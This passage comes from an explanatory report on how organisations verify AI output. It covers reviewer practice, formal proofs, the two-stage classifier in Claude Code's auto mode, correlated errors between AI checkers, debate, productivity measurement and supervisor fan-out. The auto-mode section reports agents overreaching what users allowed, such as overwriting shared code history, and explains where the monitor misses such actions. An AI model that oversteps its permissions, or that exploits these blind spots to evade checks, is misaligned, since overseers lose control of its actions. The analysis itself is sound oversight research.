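Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well people perform with and without it. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, compares scheduled practice without AI to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot, and argues that institutions should require such practice instead of relying on individuals' good intentions. Singh and colleagues report that Shell applies a similar rule to everyday work, requiring early-career staff to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

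Suppose the insurer has its reviewers decide 50 of the 1,000 daily claims without seeing the AI's drafts. Each of these takes ten minutes instead of three, which adds almost six hours a day to the 50 the insurer already spends on checking. It should choose the claims at random, so that reviewers also practise on long files. If a senior colleague settles any disagreements with the AI, the exercise will also catch some errors that ordinary review would miss.

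The unaided decisions also give the insurer a record of its reviewers' skill. To measure that skill fairly, specialists also need to check some cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed, since both may be wrong. If handlers used to get 10% of claims wrong and now get 15% wrong on similar claims, 5% practice isn't enough to maintain their skill. The insurer can raise that share until the decline stops, without guessing the values of φ and γ.

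## Using machines to check, and checking work too hard for the reviewer

The insurer could run a machine check on all 1,000 drafts every day at little cost, and its accuracy wouldn't fall after the fiftieth draft. How much human reading it could replace depends on what passing the check shows about a draft. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the checks available to AI systems that do research, with formal proof at the top, then tests that run the output, and a model's opinion at the bottom. The table ranks the insurer's checks in the same way and adds comparison with records.

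| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A stated property holds for every input the proof covers | Whether it is the right property | The payment program never pays more than the policy limit |
| Tests | The program gave the expected result in the cases tried | All the other cases | The program pays the right amount on 200 old claims |
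| Comparison with records | The output matches the record | Whether the record is correct and relevant | Every clause the draft quotes appears in the policy |
| A second AI's opinion | Another model found no fault | Errors that both models make | A model reads the file and the draft and looks for mistakes |

### Formal proof

To verify a program formally, someone writes a specification, which states a property the program should have, and a proof that the program has it, both in a language a computer can check. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI well. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again, so nobody needs to read the proof to trust it.

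Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

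The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. They can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, since even a 20-byte input can take about 10⁴⁸ values. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs. Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

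The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the computer, in which a single-threaded program runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. It also covers only the stated properties. An image library could pass and yet return the wrong picture, because a program can give a wrong answer and still exit normally.

### Whether the proved statement is the right one

Suppose the insurer proves that its payment program never pays more than the policy limit. A program that refuses every claim would satisfy that specification, and so would one that uses a misread limit, if the proof assumes the limit is correct. People still have to decide whether the specification and its assumptions describe what the insurer needs.

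Even specialists find specifications difficult to get right. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. They also found that two specifications of the same task can differ because each formalises a different but defensible reading of it. A proof checker can't determine which reading the user intended.

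The problem gets worse when an AI writes the specification as well as the proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to translate some of Anthropic's software into a formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how much expertise it needs, but the CLEVER audit supports them.

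Errors can also enter between the proof and the running software. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* gives the example of HACL\*, a formally verified cryptographic library. Its users found bugs in the unverified code that adapts it to different machines. Users also have to trust the compilers that turn the proved source code into a working program. Anthropic and Theorem avoided having to trust a compiler by proving properties of the compiled programs, but their model of the processor and operating system still has to match the real ones.

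A specification is usually much shorter than the program, so a reviewer can examine it closely. The reviewer can also test it on programs known to be bad, much as seeded errors are used to test reviewers. If the specification accepts a program that refuses every claim, it needs another condition.

### Tests and comparison with records

Tests are easier to write than proofs, but they catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in each, and people who read the tests may not notice, as Kaufman and colleagues' experiment with assertions showed.

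Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks rules its developers never wrote down. For example, the insurer's program may run smoothly while paying the same invoice twice. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with AI models, and the simplest worked best.

The insurer can't test most of its output by running it, because it is prose, but it can compare parts of each draft with its records. In the error profile, 4 of the 20 wrong drafts quoted a clause that didn't exist and 2 contained a wrong total. A program could find all six by searching the policy and redoing the sums.

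At that rate, 12 of the 40 wrong drafts each day have one of these errors. Suppose the reviewers' usual 24 catches include all four wrong totals and half of the eight invented clauses. If a program takes over both checks, it finds all 12, and the reviewers still find 16 of the other 28, so 12 errors escape instead of 16. The reviewers' own detection rate falls from 60% to 57% because the program has taken some of the easier errors, and a manager who tracked only that rate would think supervision had got worse.

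Other comparisons are less exact. A program could list which of a file's documents the draft never mentions. This would expose many omissions, but it would also flag correct drafts that left out irrelevant papers. A clause can appear in the policy word for word without applying to the claim, so someone still has to judge whether it applies.

### A two-stage AI checker

No record shows whether an agent's action goes beyond what the user wanted. Claude Code's auto mode, described in Anthropic's March 2026 engineering report, uses an AI classifier to judge this. The classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the professional testers did.

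Actions that only read files skip the classifier. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. The classifier examines the rest, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking.
2. If the filter flags an action, the same model looks at it again and reasons before it decides.

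The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the results of those actions or the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse at recognising overreach.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real overreaching actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

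| | False alarms | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions the filter flagged, so it can cancel false alarms but can't catch anything the filter let through. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 10,000 actions overreach. The filter alone would stop 28 of them and block 847 harmless actions. With both stages, the classifier would stop 25 and block 40 harmless actions. Adding the reasoning stage would therefore let three more overreaching actions through but cause about 800 fewer interruptions.

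Anthropic could also have reduced false alarms by making the filter more reluctant to block, but the filter would then have missed far more overreaching actions. Its d′ is about 2.9, and at that sensitivity a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.4% would catch only 59% of them. The two stages together catch 83% at the same false alarm rate, a d′ of about 3.6. Reasoning therefore seems to make the classifier better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, assuming the bell-curve model behind d′ fits a classifier.

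The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overreach that somebody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as allowed by the user. For example, it treated one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. Users might avoid some of these misses by saying exactly what the agent may do.

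When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks a person.

### Why two checkers are not twice as good

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which keeps false alarms low. An organisation more worried about misses can instead send a draft to a person if either of two AI checkers flags it.

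Suppose each checker misses 20% of wrong drafts. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same draft 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they have the same blind spots, both miss close to 20%, and the second checker adds almost nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers everything in between:

joint misses = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

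Here m₁ and m₂ are the checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, which requires equal miss rates. If both miss rates are 20%, the formula reduces to 4% + 16% × ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Wrong drafts both miss | Missed by both, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.6 |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 3.3 |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 3.9 |
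| 1 | 20.0% | 8.0 |

The two middle correlations come from an experiment in which 15 open-weight models judged the same true and false claims. The researchers read the models' judgements from their written answers and, using simple classifiers called probes, from their internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 between two models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families.

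Using a checker from a different developer barely reduced shared errors in this experiment, although organisations often choose one for that reason. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%), although the correlation was again lower.

This can happen because joint misses depend on the checkers' accuracy as well as their similarity. In the insurer's example, using a second checker from a different family lowers joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the same family but using a second checker that misses 15% of errors instead of 20% lowers them to 8.1%.

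Gorbett and colleagues tested simple claims, and note that errors may be more closely correlated when one model checks another's work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors when it compared forecasts by three older models, including GPT-4o, on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These correlations also reflect how far each forecast was off, so we can't put them into the formula for misses. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

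A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker flags 5% of correct drafts, independently of the other, reviewers receive about 94 correct drafts a day instead of 48.

Supervisors can expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They can ask each model to judge a statement and its opposite separately, such as "the policy covers this damage" and "the policy does not cover this damage". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for models' tendency to answer yes, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. It can't expose the rest, because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent.

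The insurer can find out what a second checker adds by running it on the wrong drafts that the first checker missed and specialists found. This also shows whether the second checker overlooks the kinds of mistake that the drafting AI makes.

### Work that reviewers cannot judge unaided

Sometimes no proof or record shows whether a model's answer is right, and the reviewer lacks the knowledge or time to work it out. The reviewer might then look for flaws in the model's reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models are solving more hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves reviewers with less evidence.

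Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people could improve the results of an AI that was usually better than they were. They gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people without specialist training questions from nine sources, covering facts, long texts, expert science and whether someone was being deceptive. On the main test set, GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, while the majority answer among the people who tried each question was right 49.9% of the time. The best method of routing questions to either the AI or people got only 69.3% right, partly because the AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of the questions.

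The researchers then focused on 122 items where the AI had low confidence. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | Accuracy on the 122 items |
|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% |
| AI alone | 37.7% |
| People who saw the AI's top two answers | 38.3% |

People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the items the AI had got right. On the items it had got wrong, the rise was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. About two thirds of the overall gain came from items where accepting the AI's answer would have been enough. People with the AI's help did better than the AI alone by less than one item out of 122.

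People tended to stick with the first answer even when the second was right. Wrong suggestions were especially harmful on tedious questions, where people used them as a shortcut. Suggestions helped more when checking was easy, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text.

Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into parts and send people the parts it was least sure of. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science, though both figures come from small numbers of questions. Splitting the question made no difference on deception, because the AI broke up the wrong task. It divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

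Experts might catch more of the AI's mistakes than these participants did, and a newer model might make different ones. The study still suggests that showing people more of an AI's answers isn't enough to help them notice when all the answers are wrong.

### Critiques and debates

A reviewer can also have an AI argue against the answer. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it when an opponent points it out.

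*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people on subjects that few of them knew much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Some participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements. The researchers set up half of these sessions so that the AI argued for the false one.

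| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a weighted vote of several people | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Single AI advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gains from a debate and from a debate followed by a vote were statistically significant. The other two changes were not, so the experiment doesn't establish that people applied what they had learned to related questions.

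The result for single debates is encouraging but modest. Participants started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended less than eight points above it. Those who heard a single advocate started ten points higher than the debate group, so they had less to correct. Their final score is about what we would expect if they had believed the advocate, since the advocate was as likely to defend the false statement as the true one.

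Debate was less reliable when weaker AI models acted as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. AI judges can still be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging debates about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

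*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. It used AI judges on code and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. One AI proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. It made no difference in two pairings of judge and critic. In both, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge verified much less once the critic was involved, treating its objections as evidence in themselves. People could make the same mistake by accepting a critique as readily as an answer.

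Most of the benefit came from a single critique. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, but they would add to the human reviewer's reading time. A debate as long as Carro and colleagues' is about 600 words, which takes 2.4 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading one for each of the insurer's 1,000 drafts would take 40 hours a day, while reading a 100-word critique of each would take under seven.

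These experiments don't show whether one critique would help human reviewers as much as a debate. The insurer could find out by giving half its reviewers critiques of a mix of correct drafts and drafts with seeded errors. An AI told to criticise may find fault with correct drafts too. Like explanations, critiques would probably help most when they are easy to check.

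## Working out whether supervised AI work saves time and money

Prompting an AI, checking its output and fixing its mistakes can together take longer than doing the work by hand. AI saves time on a task only if

prompting + checking + (share of outputs that need repair × repair time) < time by hand

For example, a memo might take 30 minutes to write without AI. With AI, prompting takes 3 minutes, checking takes 12, and 30% of drafts need another 25 minutes of repair. The average time with AI is 3 + 12 + 0.30 × 25 = 22.5 minutes, a saving of 7.5 minutes per memo. The table shows what happens when one of these figures changes.

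| | Prompting | Checking | Average repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 22.5 min |
| Checking takes 20 minutes | 3 | 20 | 7.5 | 30.5 min |
| Only 10% of drafts need repair | 3 | 12 | 2.5 | 17.5 min |
| No draft needs repair | 3 | 12 | 0 | 15 min |

If checking takes 20 minutes, there is no gain. In the last row, the AI makes no mistakes, but the memo still takes half as long as it would by hand because someone has to check it to know that it has none.

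Checking time therefore limits how much even an excellent AI can save. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates this limit for GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review its draft. Even if no draft needed real repair, an expert using GPT-5 would finish only 3.56 times faster (404 / 113.5). Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If experts had to redo the other 61% from scratch, they would be only 1.12 times faster. Newer models write better drafts, which raises the 1.12 figure, but the speed-up can't exceed 3.7 times unless review gets faster.

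In *GDPval* (2025), the paper that introduced these tasks, an expert who is unhappy with a draft can ask for another before doing the work alone. For the memo, a second attempt takes another 15 minutes of prompting and checking and saves 25 minutes of repair if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. First attempts succeed 70% of the time, but second attempts probably succeed less often, because a memo that went wrong once is likely to be harder than average.

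AI work on long projects needs more repair. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and web apps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of these projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. If a client had to redo every failed project from scratch, AI would save time only when prompting and checking took less than 15.8% of the time the project takes by hand. People can often salvage part of a failed attempt, so AI can still save time when checking takes somewhat longer than that. Newer models' work still needs repair. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

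### Adding escaped errors and the AI's price

The rule so far covers only the mistakes that the reviewer finds. Including those the reviewer misses means adding the share of outputs that contain one, multiplied by the average loss it causes. If 2% of the AI-assisted memos go out wrong, the saving of 7.5 minutes per memo disappears once the average mistake wastes more than 375 minutes (7.5 / 0.02), or just over six hours. People who write memos by hand also make mistakes, so only the difference between the two error rates counts.

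Leaving escaped errors out of the calculation makes careless checking look efficient. Cutting the check from 12 minutes to 6 saves 6 minutes a memo, but if it also raises escaped errors from 2% to 4% of memos, it wastes time overall whenever each escaped error causes more than 300 minutes of extra work.

The AI's price matters too. At the software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By our calculation, the April figure is about $19 for each code change a developer submitted.

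### What it costs to catch an error

The insurer's reviewers spend three minutes on each of 1,000 drafts, or 50 hours a day. At $40 an hour, review costs $2,000 a day, or $2 a draft. The reviewers catch 24 errors, so each one costs $83 to catch. In general,

cost per error caught = cost of reviewing one output / (p × d)

If the AI improves until only 1% of drafts are wrong and reviewers still detect 60% of errors, they catch 6 a day at $333 each. If they detect only 30%, each error caught costs $667. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, the cost per error caught at 60% detection rises from $83 to $97 when 4% of drafts are wrong, and from $333 to $388 when 1% are wrong.

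Paying $333 to catch an error is still worthwhile if the error would have cost more than that. Errors have become rarer, but each one may do as much harm as before. If a wrongly refused claim costs $1,000 in appeals and compensation, catching six a day prevents $6,000 of losses for $2,000 of review. If a typical error costs $100 to put right, the same review loses money.

The average can also hide where review is worthwhile. At a 4% error rate, the 300 drafts with the lowest confidence scores contain 32 of the 40 errors:

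| Drafts | Cost of review | Errors caught | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 least confident | $600 | 19 | $31 |
| Other 700 | $1,400 | 5 | $292 |
| All 1,000 | $2,000 | 24 | $83 |

If an error costs $150, reading the other 700 drafts costs nearly twice what it saves, so the insurer should read only the small sample of them it needs to track how many confident errors the AI makes. If it relied on the average of $83, it would wrongly conclude that it should read everything.

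### Timing programmers with and without AI

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

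Screen recordings show that checking accounted for only part of the extra time. Developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that would be about 11 minutes of checking and cleanup and 5 of waiting. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so much of the prompting and checking produced nothing they could use.

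The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They also knew their large, mature projects well, so an AI had less to add. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the new ones. The margins of error for both figures include zero.

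The true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) supports this explanation with a reanalysis that estimates a speed-up of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR decided that the results were too unreliable to measure the current effect and set out to redesign the experiment.

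One alternative is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working by hand. The work is also easy to check, since anyone can time the program.

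Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One explanation is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project hardly needs. The break-even rule exaggerates the gain on such tasks because nobody would have spent the time to do them by hand.

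An organisation can find out more by timing a sample of its own work. The time records used in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) are a good model. For experts working with AI, they include time spent setting up the task, prompting, monitoring, reviewing, correcting and waiting for output. Records that leave out waiting or correcting make AI look faster than it is.

### More code and slower review

Programmers may write code faster without their employer finishing more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared early adopters of AI coding tools with later adopters and non-adopters, across about 700 firms. After firms introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and changes submitted for review by 23%. The number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more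 changes back for revision, so Chen and Stratton identify review as the bottleneck.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that AI-written code changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to approval, even after allowing for size. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring engineering teams. Individual developers produced more, but review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than their output.

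Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, is more optimistic. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculates from this that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is uncertain when people have eight times as much to review.

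Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, but a typical study used only five. Counting lines of code can show a large gain at a firm where counting finished tasks would show none.

### Surveys about rework

Outside programming, most figures on the cost of checking come from surveys, several of them run by companies with something to sell. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) cites two. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, surveyed 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies and reported that rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI saved. Researchers at Stanford and BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, surveyed 1,150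 US employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't, and reported that each piece took nearly two hours to deal with. Tech.co's *What Is the AI Rework Tax?* reports that reviewing and correcting took up 26% of the time saved. That figure comes from Tech.co's own research, and the site earns commission on products it links to.

Some press coverage claims much more than these numbers support. Wilkins (2026) wrote in the headline of *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* that errors were erasing any productivity gains. But someone who saves five hours and loses 40% of that to rework is still three hours ahead. The two-hour figure for workslop can't show a net loss either, unless we know how often people receive it.

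A sender can save time with AI while the team loses it. If AI saves the sender 30 minutes on each document and a colleague loses two hours to each bad one, the team loses time overall once more than a quarter of the documents are bad. The sender could still truthfully report a saving in a survey.

This may affect even the best of the surveys. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which most people who used AI frequently reported no change in mental effort. That is some evidence that checking doesn't exhaust most people who use AI, though they might be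 checking very little.

### Why checking is sometimes cheap

Trattner, who directs a research centre on media technology, asked three Norwegian news organisations what human checking costs them. At VG, the country's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each new article, about 200 a day. A second model checks the suggestions, then a journalist checks those that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system.

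At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily, AI writes a short version of each finished story. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the story's reporter takes between a few seconds and two minutes to check this summary, compared with three to five minutes to write one by hand. With 15 to 20 stories a day, this would save reporters 15 to 100 minutes in total, minus the time spent fixing about one summary in ten. An editor then spends another minute or two on each summary, which could cancel the saving on some stories unless editors would have read handwritten summaries anyway.

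These are estimates, because none of the three organisations had measured the time. VG's owner and Bergens Tidende also help fund Trattner's centre. Vold said the summaries "almost never" contain invented facts and that the paper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. But nobody has tested how many errors the reporters catch.

Checking is quick at Bergens Tidende because the reporter already knows what the summary should say. An office worker who receives an AI-written analysis first has to find out what a correct one would look like. Knowing when to stop checking is also hard. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering whom Wilkins quotes, points out that people usually know when something they are making is finished. Someone checking for errors doesn't know whether there are any, or where they might be.

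The same contrast applies to the insurer. If a claims handler reads the file, decides the claim and has the AI write the letter, checking the letter might take a minute, but the AI saves little because the handler has already done most of the work. If the AI reads the file and decides, it could save much more, but the handler has to open the file to notice a missing document. Machine checks can avoid this trade-off for totals and quotations.

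### Whether verification will stay expensive

Catalini and colleagues expect the cost of checking to matter more as AI improves. In their model, automation gets cheaper, while verification stays tied to human time and to how long people must wait to see a result's effects. This sorts tasks into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify the result | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
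| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As AI gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Tasks that people can't afford to verify enter the runaway risk zone, where a firm may profit from using AI unchecked because it keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm.

At the insurer's figures of $1 to produce a draft and $2 to review it, a hundredfold drop in the cost of production reduces the total only from $3 to $2.01. Review then accounts for almost the whole cost, which creates pressure to review less, because that is the only large saving left.

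Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can verify AI's work, because AI takes over the junior work that would have taught them how. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray cites research showing that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. That fall doesn't by itself show that fewer people will be able to check the work later.

The argument depends on verification remaining limited by human time. Chen and Stratton's results support this, since the firms wrote more code but didn't finish significantly more software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes a company that fits the argument less well. Its code changes grew 3.1 times while its reviewers grew only 1.5 times, and it still released the changes. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about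 19% to 84%. People left written comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%.

If the AI reviewers catch as many faults as people did, human time no longer limits verification of this kind of code; otherwise, the company has entered the runaway risk zone. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that the AI reviewers do catch as many, but that measure would miss faults nobody had noticed. The company could test this by giving human and AI reviewers code seeded with the same errors.

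Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI is a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. The correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured suggest that this argument is partly right, although a second model still catches many of the errors that the first misses.

The time a person needs for each check isn't fixed either. A proof checker can replace hours of reading, and a reporter can check a summary in seconds. The premise is most convincing for work that only a knowledgeable person can check, such as deciding whether a policy clause applies to a claim. For that work, cheaper AI will make checking a larger share of the cost.

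## How many people supervision takes, and who does the work

Reading the insurer's 1,000 drafts takes 50 hours a day at three minutes each. If each reviewer reads for seven hours a shift, the insurer needs at least 50 / 7, or just over seven people. That leaves no slack for a busy morning, so a safer estimate also allows for the share of the time that reviewers should be busy:

reviewers needed = outputs × review time / (reading time per shift × busy share)

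If reviewers are busy 80% of the time, the insurer needs 3,000 minutes / (420 × 0.8), or 8.9 reviewers, so it should have nine. Being one reviewer short does little harm if the drafts can wait until the next morning. It matters more when an AI agent, a robot or a car with passengers has stopped and is waiting for an answer.

### The fan-out rule

Robotics researchers studied this problem when they wanted one person to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. Together they give the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up:

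attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can run. It equals 1 divided by the attention demand, or

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An agent that runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention has a fan-out of 20 / 5 + 1 = 5. The supervisor spends 5 minutes on each of five agents in turn and returns to the first after 25 minutes, just as it needs attention again. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used similar measurements to work out which teams of robots one person could manage.

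Real agents don't ask for help at such regular intervals. The table shows the average results if both times vary randomly around the same means, and each agent that asks for help stops working until the supervisor gets to it. We calculated these results with a standard queueing model.

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Average wait for attention | Requests handled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2.3 min | 6.6 |
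| 5 | 80% | 6.2 min | 9.6 |
| 6 | 88% | 9.0 min | 10.6 |
| 8 | 97% | 16.3 min | 11.6 |

With five agents, the supervisor is idle a fifth of the time, because sometimes no agent needs help and at other times several do. A sixth agent fills some of that idle time and gets more work done, but every agent then waits longer. This helps explain why *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest useful team is always at least as big as the fan-out rule suggests. In its simulations of robots surveying an area, the order in which the supervisor handled requests also made a large difference.

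Fan-out is harder to apply to AI agents, because neglect time should measure how long an agent can work *acceptably* without attention, and agents often make mistakes and continue without detecting them. If neglect time were measured only by requests for help, an agent that never asked would appear to have unlimited fan-out, however bad its work was. A supervisor therefore has to estimate neglect time from checks of the agent's work as well as from its requests. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that takes more account of the human element and predicts team size more accurately than the usual models.

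### Why busy reviewers cause long waits

In the simplest model of a review queue, one reviewer deals with outputs in the order they arrive, and

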